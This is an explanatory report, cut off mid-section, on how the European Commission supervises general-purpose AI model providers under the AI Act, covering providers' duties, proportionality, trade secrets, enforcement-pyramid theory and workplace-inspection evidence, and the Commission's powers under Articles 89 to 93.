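# Proportionate enforcement and confidentiality of information in the supervision of AI model providers

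## Who supervises AI model providers, and under what law?

Supervising AI model providers means checking that the companies that develop large AI models obey the law on those models, and correcting them when they do not. In the European Union, that law is the Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, and the supervisor is the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Act was proposed in April 2021 and entered into force in August 2024 (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Lawmakers added the rules on models late in the negotiations, and the rest of the Act follows the pattern of EU product safety legislation. They amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended Act.

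### Models, systems and providers

Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become a component of many different applications. Large language models are the most familiar example. An AI system is what a person or business uses, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. One model may underlie thousands of systems, many of them made by other companies, and a flaw in the model can affect all of them.

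The provider of a model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. This applies whether or not customers pay, and wherever the company is based. A provider outside the EU must normally appoint a representative in the EU before placing the model on the market there. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

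### What providers must do

Article 53 gives every provider four main duties:

- to write technical documentation of the model, covering how it was trained and tested and how it scored, and to hand it to the authorities on request;
- to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties;
- to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect the opt-outs by which authors and publishers reserve their rights;
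- to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Providers have to publish only the training summary. They need to share the technical documentation only when an authority asks for it, and they may leave trade secrets out of the information they give business customers. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters public are exempt from both documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

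Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that could come from the most capable models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative.

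Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties under Article 55. They must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

### Who enforces what, and since when

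The Commission has exclusive power to supervise AI model providers. It does this through its AI Office, which is part of the Commission, not a separate agency. The Act's references to the Office legally mean the Commission. National authorities cannot fine a provider for breaching its duties as a model provider, but they can ask the Commission to act.

National market surveillance authorities, which also police product safety, supervise most AI systems. The Digital Omnibus assigned two groups of systems to the AI Office. The first is systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, with exceptions that include critical infrastructure, policing and the courts. The second is systems that form part of the very large online platforms and search engines that the EU has designated under its Digital Services Act. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises systems that EU institutions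 use.

If a small German firm builds a recruitment tool on an OpenAI model, OpenAI answers to the AI Office for the model and the German firm answers to a German authority for the tool. For ChatGPT, OpenAI answers to the AI Office for both the model and the application. The link between the AI Office and national authorities is a weak point. A national authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model may ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents, systems that pursue goals with little human oversight, blur these responsibilities further and could delay intervention.

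The duties of model providers have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year the Commission had no power to enforce them, and the AI Office collected information and held informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had powers that range from requests for information to fines and, the most severe, withdrawal of a model from the market. The Act's confidentiality article took effect with the duties in 2025, so the information companies submitted was legally protected a year before the Commission could compel them to provide it.

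Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. A company can therefore have some models under full enforcement and others still in the transition period, and the law firm WSGR advises providers to determine which models are in each group and to document their reasoning. The Digital Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not change the dates for model providers.

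### The Code of Practice

The statutory duties, such as to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", are short and give providers very little practical guidance. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, supplies the detail. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, and the chapter on safety and security is for the few whose models carry systemic risk.

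Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. A company that does not sign must show by other adequate means that it meets the same duties, and the Commission must then assess the company's own method. Signatories remain bound by the Act, as Kroet (2025) noted. The Code does not give them the "presumption of conformity" that a formal European technical standard would, and it serves as a stopgap until such a standard exists.

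The European Commission lists 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The number has changed since the start of August 2025, when Kroet reported about 26. xAI, which develops the Grok models, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must prove its compliance on transparency and copyright another way. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign. The large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the list either. Bertuzzi also reported that signatories were expected to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration had complained that the Commission was forcing American companies to sign.

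A second code, easy to confuse with this one, covers the labelling of AI-generated images, sound, video and text. Meta did accept that code, according to De Biase (2026) in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*, but it has no bearing on whether a provider manages systemic risk.

### Proportionality, by way of an example

Proportionality is a general principle of EU law. It binds the Commission whenever it places a burden on a company, whether a fine or a request for a file. A measure must pass three tests. It must be suitable, meaning that it can contribute to a legitimate aim. It must be necessary, meaning that no milder measure would achieve the aim equally well. And its burden must not be out of balance with its benefit, which lawyers call proportionality in the strict sense.

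If a regulator checking a provider's copyright policy asked for all of the provider's training data, the request would probably pass the suitability test, which only requires a measure to contribute to its aim. Officials could search the data for works whose owners had opted out. But the provider's duty is to have a policy that detects and respects opt-outs, and the data alone would not settle whether it had met that duty, because text does not by itself show when an owner opted out or when the provider's crawler (the program that collects web pages) fetched the page.

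Demanding the full data fails the necessity test, at least as a first step. The regulator could first read the policy and compare it with the published training summary. It could ask for the crawler's settings and logs, or name a few hundred works and have the provider search for them while officials watch. The regulator would have a case for demanding the full data only if the answers were evasive or contradictory.

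Even if the regulator could demand a provider's training data, it would still have to weigh what it could learn against the harm the demand could cause. Competitors would want to see the data, which probably contains personal information about people with no connection to the case, and a second copy could also be stolen. A vague complaint from one publisher would hardly justify these risks. Solid evidence that the provider had ignored opt-outs on a large scale might, particularly if officials inspected the data on the provider's premises and took no copy.

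Parts of the Act apply the same reasoning. Under Article 78, authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. Article 74, in Osborne Clarke's text, is stricter about the source code of high-risk systems. An authority gets the code only if it needs it to judge conformity, and only after testing and checks based on the provider's data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. Training data for those systems is less protected because the authority need not exhaust other methods first, although its access must stay within what its task requires. Article 74 covers systems, not models, so the protection of a model's training data depends more on the general principle.

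### What counts as a trade secret

Training data is also a good example of what companies call a trade secret. Under the EU's 2016 trade secrets directive, to which the AI Act refers, information is a trade secret if it meets three conditions. It must be secret, meaning that people who normally deal with such information do not generally know it and cannot easily get it. It must have commercial value because it is secret. And its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. EU procedural texts often use "business secret" in much the same sense.

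The conditions exclude more information than companies sometimes suggest. A provider that describes its training recipe at a conference no longer meets the first condition, and one that leaves the recipe in an open folder probably fails the third. A data set made up entirely of public web pages can still qualify, because the selection, filtering and proportions of the mixture may be secret. An embarrassing test result is a harder case. Keeping it secret spares the company bad press, but it is doubtful whether that counts as commercial value under the definition.

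Calling something a trade secret does not entitle a provider to withhold it from the AI Office. Articles 53 and 55 assume that the authorities will obtain trade secrets, and apply the Act's confidentiality rules to them. The definition of a trade secret mostly affects who else may see the information afterwards.

### A regulator that depends on what companies tell it

Under this scheme, the provider measures its own computing power, notifies the Commission, writes the documentation, runs the evaluations and decides, in the first instance, whether something that went wrong was a serious incident. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter in which three civil society organisations complain that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They say the EU should build the capacity to verify these declarations, for instance on computing use and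 evaluation results. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, adds that the meaning of "compliance" and "safety" still depends partly on criteria the companies set for themselves. Access to a model would not fully solve this problem, since an outsider can rerun a test without learning why the company thought the test was enough.

The AI Office also has other sources of information. The European Commission has opened one channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on models, and a panel of 60 independent experts can alert the Office to risks. The Office can also evaluate models itself, but such work takes deep technical expertise, which, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, governments struggle to pay for and keep. The threat of a fine for misleading answers helps only when the regulator can recognize them, and a formal request usually yields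 only the information the regulator thought to ask for.

So the regulator needs candour as well as documents. It needs an engineer, for example, to mention a strange test result without being asked. Some pressure helps, because a company that expects no consequences has little reason to volunteer bad news. The open letter calls on the Commission to follow its questions with every further step the law allows. But a company has even less reason to speak up if each admission becomes evidence for the largest possible fine, or if its technical details may reach a competitor. It will be candid only if it trusts the regulator to enforce the law proportionately and keep its information confidential.

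## Why do regulators escalate in stages?

Most regulators that can fine companies ask, advise and warn them first, and keep severe penalties for those that do not respond. This is sometimes timidity, but there are also good reasons for it. The first is that it is hard to make companies obey through fines alone.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed treating lawbreaking as an ordinary economic choice. In the reprinted essay, Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*, a person commits an offence if it promises more than the same time and money would bring elsewhere. Let p be the probability of conviction, f the punishment expressed in money, Y the income from the offence, and U the value the person puts on a given income. The expected value of the offence is then

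pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y).

A company that cares only about its average profit complies if p × f is greater than its gain from the breach.

Suppose an AI provider can save €30 million by skipping the safety tests on a new model. If the regulator is certain to find out, any fine above €30 million will deter the company. If the chance of detection is 50%, the fine has to exceed €60 million. At 5% it has to exceed €600 million, and at 1%, €3 billion.

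In theory, the state can save money by imposing enormous fines rarely, because inspectors and courts cost money while a fine only moves it from one party to another. Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, society loses least when the chance of conviction is close to zero and the punishment is correspondingly huge. The conclusion changes if offenders like risk, because they then respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. Becker thought the available crime statistics suggested that offenders do like risk.

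The larger problem is credibility, because a company responds to the penalty it expects, which may be far below the one in the statute. If the provider thinks the regulator would impose the €600 million fine only one time in five, the expected cost of the breach drops from €30 million to €6 million. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) gives examples of penalties so harsh that they are rarely used. A regulator whose only effective sanction is to take a television station off the air will hardly ever use it. If drunk driving carries a mandatory prison sentence, many police officers will not make the arrest.

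A warning reduces the fine needed to make a company comply. Once the regulator has found the breach, told the company to fix it and set a date for another inspection, it is almost certain to detect a continued breach. A fine a little above €30 million is then enough to make the company stop, and a regulator can credibly threaten a fine of that size. But the company has paid nothing for the period before the warning, so it might as well wait until it is caught. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss this problem and argue that regulators must make delay expensive by raising penalties and inspecting more often when companies hold out.

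### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and Braithwaite, a criminologist, call their approach responsive regulation. Its best-known part is the enforcement pyramid. In their example, the regulator begins with persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes, then suspends the company's licence, and finally revokes it. The regulator escalates only when the company does not respond, and it returns to cooperation when the company complies. The figure is a pyramid because regulators should do most of their work at the bottom.

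Companies have a reason to heed a regulator's polite request if the regulator can eventually impose a severe sanction. The intermediate levels matter just as much, because a regulator with only two sanctions has no suitable response to a breach that is too small to deserve either, or so profitable that neither would deter it.

In Becker's model, offenders weigh costs and benefits. Braithwaite, who had interviewed executives and followed inspectors in several industries, found more mixed motives. For-profit nursing homes often agreed to expensive improvements even where the authorities never prosecuted anyone. Their managers said they did so because it was the law, or because the inspector was right about what the residents needed. People like this resent being treated as crooks, and may stop doing more than the rules require. Others will exploit any regulator that never punishes. Ayres and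 Braithwaite quote Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls during the Second World War and estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey as long as the threat to the dishonest 5% was credible.

A cooperative start also brings in information. Braithwaite saw coal mine safety directors take an inspector aside, describe a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix, and show the files that proved it. Inspectors who behaved like tough law enforcers learned little. But the directors also had to believe that the regulator would punish somebody, because they came forward partly to avoid being punished themselves. This may be the best argument for the pyramid when a regulator depends on what companies tell it, as the AI Office does.

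### Why cooperation can pay

Ayres and Braithwaite also explain the strategy as a game that the company and the regulator play many times. In their example, taken from the political scientist John Scholz, the owner of a factory that emits sulphur can comply in good faith or evade the rules. The regulator can overlook technical breaches if pollution falls, or it can insist on the letter of the law.

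| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| **Company complies** | Company pays $2 million; 100 tons removed | Company pays $4 million; 125 tons removed |
| **Company evades** | Company pays $1 million; 50 tons removed | Company pays $3 million; 75 tons removed |

If the company and the regulator meet only once, each does better by being uncooperative, whatever the other does. The company saves $1 million by evading in either column, and the regulator gains 25 tons by being strict in either row. The result is what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, in which the company pays $3 million to remove 75 tons, although both sides would prefer that it pay $2 million to remove 100 tons.

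The regulator and the company can avoid this problem if they deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose the regulator plays "tit for tat". It starts out flexible, and after that it is flexible if the company complied in the previous round and strict if the company evaded. A company that evades this year saves $1 million but faces a strict regulator next year. If it keeps evading, it then pays $3 million a year instead of $2 million. If it goes back to complying, it pays $4 million for one year before the regulator becomes flexible again. On these figures, and ignoring interest, complying costs less than evading if the company thinks another round is more likely than not.

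Forgiveness gives the company a reason to return to compliance, but it also keeps the punishment small. If a single breach were worth $5 million instead of $1 million, the company would commit it, accept one year of strict enforcement at an extra cost of $2 million, and then return to good terms with the regulator. To deter breaches that profitable, the regulator needs the heavier sanctions further up the pyramid.

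Ayres and Braithwaite predict that the more severe the top sanction is, the less often the regulator will need it. Research on 96 Australian agencies found several that fit this pattern. The central bank, the broadcasting tribunal and the regulators of medicines and vehicle safety had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. But Ayres and Braithwaite concede that the data could not show whether these agencies achieved more than others. An agency that was afraid of its industry would also leave its powers unused.

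### Objections and replies

Many governments and regulators have adopted the pyramid, but it has also drawn much criticism. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) collects the main objections and adds others from research on the British environment ministry.

Companies often respond more to competition or industry habits than to anything a regulator does. If most of the firms causing a problem are known to ignore advice, starting with advice wastes time. Ayres and Braithwaite answer that regulators can rarely identify the incorrigible firms in advance, and that a wrong guess may alienate a company that would have cooperated. Braithwaite later conceded part of the point. According to Baldwin and Black, he still wanted regulators to start by negotiating, but then to keep negotiating only with well-meaning firms, deter calculating ones, and remove incompetent or irrational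 ones from the market.

The AI Office supervises few enough companies to get to know each of them, so it can make these judgements better than an inspectorate that has to watch hundreds of fishing boats. Competition is a harder problem, because persuasion will not achieve much if a provider believes that releasing a model a month late will cost it more than any likely fine.

Escalating up the enforcement pyramid takes staff, evidence and political support, which can be scarce. The pyramid is also mainly a guide to responding to offenders and offers little help in finding them. Baldwin and Black describe fisheries inspectors who could check only a small proportion of boats and landings, and auditors who found the number of undetected offences "impossible to determine".

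Regulators escalate in stages partly because persuasion takes fewer resources than prosecution. Ayres and Braithwaite remark that a mining inspectorate that prosecutes at every opportunity will spend more time in court than in mines. Regulators can also get companies to bear some of the cost of their own punishment. The US Securities and Exchange Commission persuaded firms such as Gulf Oil to pay for independent lawyers, who investigated the firms and published the results.

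Starting with warnings saves a regulator time and money only as long as companies believe it has the means to escalate. British water pollution inspectors, whom the sociologist Keith Hawkins studied in the 1980s, could threaten only tiny fines, so they stressed the shame of a court appearance and acted as if prosecution were inevitable. A large AI company with good lawyers is well placed to call such a bluff, and if the regulator lost its first big case, its later warnings would be less effective.

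A regulator is "captured" when it comes to serve the industry it supervises. Ayres and Braithwaite take this risk seriously because the conditions that encourage cooperation also encourage capture: few companies, a single industry, frequent contact between the same people, and inspectors who used to work for the firms they inspect. The supervision of AI models meets at least the first two conditions, and the need for scarce technical staff makes the last one likely.

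Industry influence on a regulator is not always harmful. If lobbying stops a regulator from demanding an expensive filter after a factory owner has already installed a cleaner process, everyone gains. Influence is harmful when it persuades the regulator to stay friendly while the company cheats. The traditional remedy is to rotate inspectors, but this also breaks up the relationships that cooperation depends on.

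Ayres and Braithwaite prefer to bring in a third party, such as a trade union or an environmental group. It would see everything the regulator sees, sit in on negotiations, and be able to sue if the regulator did nothing. Baldwin and Black report doubts about who such groups would represent and whether they would cause gridlock. In AI, the group would also see the providers' trade secrets, and companies that feared leaks would probably tell the regulator less. Limiting the group's access, for example by showing it the regulator's reasons but not the technical files, would avoid some of this problem but make the group easier to mislead.

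A regulator that begins with a friendly letter may not reach stronger measures in time to prevent irreversible harm. Baldwin and Black say that where the risk is catastrophic, the regulator may have to go straight to the upper levels of the enforcement pyramid. This is a convincing objection to making the sequence compulsory, but not to a presumption of starting at the bottom that evidence of imminent serious harm can override.

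How much this helps depends on whether the regulator learns of the danger in time. Once a provider has published a model's parameters and people have copied them, no sanction can bring the model back. For this kind of harm, checks before release are more effective than any later penalty. Baldwin and Black mention such screening as one of the alternatives that the pyramid tends to obscure.

Tit for tat works only if the regulator and the firm deal with each other repeatedly. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that a purely profit-seeking firm will always exploit persuasion in a one-off encounter, and Baldwin and Black note that in some industries inspectors and companies do not meet often enough. A leading AI provider will deal with the AI Office over each new model and each serious incident, probably for years, so a small number of firms is not in itself a problem.

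However, some rounds matter more than others. One release could be worth more to a provider than years of good relations with the regulator, and a start-up that is running out of money may not expect to survive until the next round. In such cases, the regulator has to be ready to escalate quickly or stop the release.

The legal scholar Karen Yeung, whose criticism Baldwin and Black report, objects that the pyramid is unfair because it makes the response depend on how cooperative a company is rather than how serious its breach was. A cooperative company that causes widespread harm may be treated leniently, while an uncooperative one is punished heavily for a trivial breach, and both outcomes would be disproportionate.

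Guidelines can base the range of possible sanctions on the gravity of the breach and let cooperation affect the sanction only within that range, though Baldwin and Black warn that such rules can make enforcement rigid and bureaucratic. Ayres and Braithwaite insist on legal limits to each sanction and on appeals to independent courts. With these safeguards, the pyramid mainly governs the order and timing of the steps, and a company cannot escape responsibility for a serious breach by cooperating.

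Baldwin and Black also found a practical problem in England, where responsibility for illegal waste dumping was split between the ministry, local authorities and the police. When regulators send different signals, a company may not know whose warning to take seriously. The Commission largely avoids this problem with the AI Act's duties on model providers, because it alone enforces them.

### Evidence from workplaces

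It is hard to test whether the pyramid works as a whole, because researchers cannot easily assign some companies to a regulator that escalates and others to one that does not. Braithwaite's web page *Responsive Regulation* lists later research in the pyramid's favour, including a systematic review of corporate crime deterrence. The pyramid's popularity is weaker evidence that it works. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, attributes its appeal to scholars partly to its practicality and to a political climate that favoured treating regulation as a technical matter.

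Better evidence on two parts of the pyramid, inspections and publicity, comes from workplace safety in the United States, where the main regulator is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Ayres and Braithwaite thought OSHA was badly designed because it repeatedly imposed tiny fines on firms and had no serious sanction in reserve. If they were right, its inspections should have achieved little.

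*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces in dangerous California industries that the authorities had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that they had not picked, using data from 1996 to 2006. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. Sales, employment and the firms' chances of survival did not change.

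The US Department of Labor, in a review under the same title, rated this evidence as moderate. The researchers did not have the list from which the authorities had drawn the random sample, so they had to build the comparison group by matching. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip selected workplaces.

Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* summarises a larger and better test that the same team ran later. OSHA had used a lottery to choose among workplaces with very high injury rates, and this time the researchers had data on both the workplaces chosen and those not chosen, a total of 13,251. Being chosen led to 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work over four years. Among the workplaces that OSHA inspected, the reduction was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. Each inspection cost about $3,400, so avoiding one serious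 injury cost about $4,250. The researchers again found no sign of damage to the businesses.

The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. If inspections had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time. Over the following three years, OSHA also inspected 24% of the workplaces that had not been chosen, which probably made the measured effect smaller. Even inspections backed by small fines seem to do some good, but less than the California figures suggested.

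How much of this applies to AI is uncertain. Outside checks changed behaviour without measurable harm to the firms, which is encouraging, but the percentages do not apply to AI. An inspector can see a missing guardrail and researchers can count injuries across thousands of sites, whereas the AI Act's gravest risks are rare events at a few companies, and an evaluator may not recognise a dangerous capability when testing for it. Because a lottery chose the workplaces, these studies also do not show how well inspectors choose for themselves. With so few providers, the AI Office has little use for a lottery, and its results will depend heavily on which models and questions its staff pick.

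In 2009 OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) estimated the effect of this publicity by comparing cases just above the cut-off with cases just below it. These cases should be much alike apart from the publicity, so any difference in what happened afterwards is probably due to the press release.

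After an OSHA press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson teaches. The effect weakened with distance but was still visible up to 50 kilometres away. Johnson calculates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. In a draft of the same paper, Johnson (2017) conservatively put the number at 40 or more, so the exact figure deserves less weight than the direction of the result.

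The draft also shows that compliance improved only in areas where unions were strong, which suggests that employers were afraid of what their workers would do with the news. Customers can also put pressure on companies. The Sanford School reports that Starbucks dropped a flavouring supplier a week after OSHA issued a press release about the supplier.

Bad publicity might hurt a large AI provider in the same way, because its staff could easily find work elsewhere and its business customers care about safety, though nobody has tested this. Its competitors would hear of a penalty at once, wherever they were. But there are only a few dozen of them, so one announcement cannot replace 210 inspections. Publicity could also make providers less candid with the AI Office, which depends on their candour. OSHA risked less, because a safety inspector can find many hazards by walking through a factory,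 whether or not the manager is helpful.

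## What steps can the European Commission take against a provider?

The Commission can question a provider, test its model, demand changes, accept binding promises, impose a fine and, in the worst case, take the model off the market. Articles 88 to 93 of the amended Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, put a few steps in a compulsory order and leave the rest to the Commission's judgement and the principle of proportionality. This is looser than the account in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), which describes the main powers as designed to escalate in sequence. Such a sequence would be much like Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid.

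### What can start a case

Under Article 89, the AI Office may take "the necessary actions" to monitor whether providers comply with the Act and follow the Code of Practice. It does not need a complaint or a suspicion to look into a provider. For example, an official who notices that a new model has no published training summary can take the matter up the same day.

Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model, which the Act calls downstream providers, have a formal right to complain about the model's provider. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), they must identify themselves, explain why they count as downstream providers, and give reasons for alleging a breach. The Commission promises confidentiality, but a start-up may still hesitate to report the supplier of the model its product runs on,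 particularly if only a few of the supplier's customers could have noticed the problem, since the supplier might then guess who complained.

Other people have no equivalent right. Anyone may complain about an AI system, but the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties of model providers. A novelist who believes a provider ignored her opt-out can write to the AI Office, but she has no official form for her complaint and no formal role in any case that follows.

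People who work with a provider can report breaches anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool, and the EU's whistleblower directive protects them against retaliation. They are the most likely to know what a provider left out of its documentation.

The scientific panel, the 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, can send the office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. Under Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), an alert needs a majority of the panel's members, so at least 31 experts have to agree, which could be difficult in an emergency.

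The explanatory paragraph in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* describes alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations. Under Article 90, however, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, once it has informed the AI Board, but it does not have to.

### Talking first

The AI Office prefers to begin with a technical compliance dialogue. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these informal talks "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases in which talking is not enough. The Act's articles on supervising model providers do not mention such talks, so the AI Office can start them without a trigger or proof, and the provider has no duty to take part. Refusing carries no direct penalty, but a refusal or an inadequate answer can lead to a formal request about the same matters. In 2026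 the AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

The Act allows the AI Office to hold a structured dialogue with a provider before it requests information, access to a model, or measures. Before requesting access, for example, it can ask how the provider tests the model internally and what safeguards are in place. The Commission does not have to prove anything to start a dialogue. The provider may decline, because refusing a dialogue is not among the conduct that the Commission can fine under Article 101.

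A structured dialogue has legal effects that informal talks lack. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), inviting a provider to a structured dialogue restarts the five-year period within which the Commission may fine it. A structured dialogue about measures is also the only setting in which a provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

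### Requesting information

Under Article 91, the Commission may demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and any other information it needs to assess compliance, without suspecting a breach. It must give the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify the information required, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act sets no minimum deadline, but the Implementing Regulation requires the Commission to consider the interests of everyone concerned when setting the deadline. The Commission may grant an extension if the provider asks in time and gives good reasons.

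The provider must supply the information. Its lawyers may reply on its behalf, but it remains responsible for what they write. If it intentionally or negligently fails to answer or gives a misleading answer, the Commission may fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to every other fine on a model provider.

Providers that have not signed the Code of Practice can expect more of these requests and will have to answer in more detail, according to the Commission guidelines that Christoph cites.

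### Is a "simple request" voluntary?

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, under the title "Simple request for information". The word "simple" matters because EU law often distinguishes between a simple request, which a company may decline to answer, and a request by decision, which it must answer. In either case, the regulator can fine the company for a misleading reply.

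The Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted this distinction in Article 75a, which applies to AI systems but not to models. When the AI Office sends a simple request about an AI system, it must tell the company that there is "no obligation" to provide the information.

Article 91 does not distinguish between simple requests and compulsory decisions. In the official text, the European Commission's *Article 91*, the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 expressly allows a fine for failing to comply. The warnings that each request must include also suggest that answering is compulsory. A simple request about an AI system must warn of fines for incorrect or misleading answers, while a decision must also warn of fines for incomplete ones. Article 91 requires a warning about incomplete answers too, so its requests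 resemble decisions.

Article 101 clearly allows the Commission to fine a provider that does not answer a request for information. A provider could object that Article 91 does not require such a request to warn about fines for silence, whereas a request for access to a model must mention the fine for refusing, but this argument is weak. The word "request" also does not imply that compliance is optional. The Act uses the same word for the withdrawal of a model, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses to withdraw one.

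A provider almost certainly has to answer, whatever the title. The title could still make it harder for the Commission to fine a provider that doesn't answer. If the Commission's letter had also described the reply as voluntary, a court would probably hold the Commission to that.

The title also affects a provider's access to the courts. EU courts hear challenges only to acts with binding legal effects, so a provider can probably challenge a request only if it must answer it. The procedure seems more formal when the scientific panel asks for a request to be issued. In Springlex's *Article 16 Processing the request for assistance* (2025), the AI Office "may prepare a decision for the Commission" to issue the request, after considering the need to protect trade secrets. But "decision" may only mean the choice to send the request.

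### Evaluating the model

Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model on two grounds, and it must consult the AI Board in either case. It can check compliance if the information it has gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks at EU level without first requesting information, but only for models with systemic risk. Such an investigation typically follows an alert from the scientific panel, though the Act does not require one.

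The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. If it needs access to the model, it must adopt a decision that gives its reasons and sets a deadline, and it can fine a provider that refuses.

Christoph describes the AI Office's unit for models with systemic risk as small, and qualified outside evaluators as even scarcer. This limits enforcement as well as testing, because the Commission cannot demand measures against a systemic risk until it has evaluated the model.

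### Demanding changes

The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to demand three kinds of measures from a provider "where necessary and appropriate". A provider that ignores any of them may be fined.

The mildest step the Commission can take is to demand that the provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, for example by completing the technical documentation, adopting a copyright policy or appointing a representative in the EU. The Commission has to identify the duty the provider is not meeting, but it does not have to evaluate the model first.

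The Commission may also demand measures to reduce a systemic risk at EU level if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The Commission does not need to show that the provider broke the law. A company could follow the Code of Practice fully and still have to add safeguards because the AI Office's tests found a risk that the company's own tests had missed.

Article 93 lists the duties that the Commission can order a provider to comply with, but the list omits Article 55, which contains the additional duties for models with systemic risk. If a provider fails to report a serious incident, the Commission can fine it and use Article 91 to demand the facts. If a provider protects its model badly against theft, the Commission can fine it, but before ordering better security it would have to evaluate the model and find serious cause for concern. Its other option under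 Article 93 would be to restrict the model's availability. The omission may be a drafting oversight, but the Digital Omnibus left it in place.

The Commission's most severe measures are restricting a model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it. Article 93 does not require an evaluation first, so the Commission could in theory demand a recall without having tested the model. A court would be very unlikely to uphold that demand as proportionate unless the danger was grave and no milder measure would have worked. In September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier reserved such measures for "extreme cases", as quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

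The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawal stops further supply of a system, while recall means having systems that customers already have returned to the provider, taken out of service or disabled. If the same meanings apply to models, a provider that runs a model on its own servers can recall it by switching off access, but one that has published the model's parameters can only stop offering them.

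### Binding commitments

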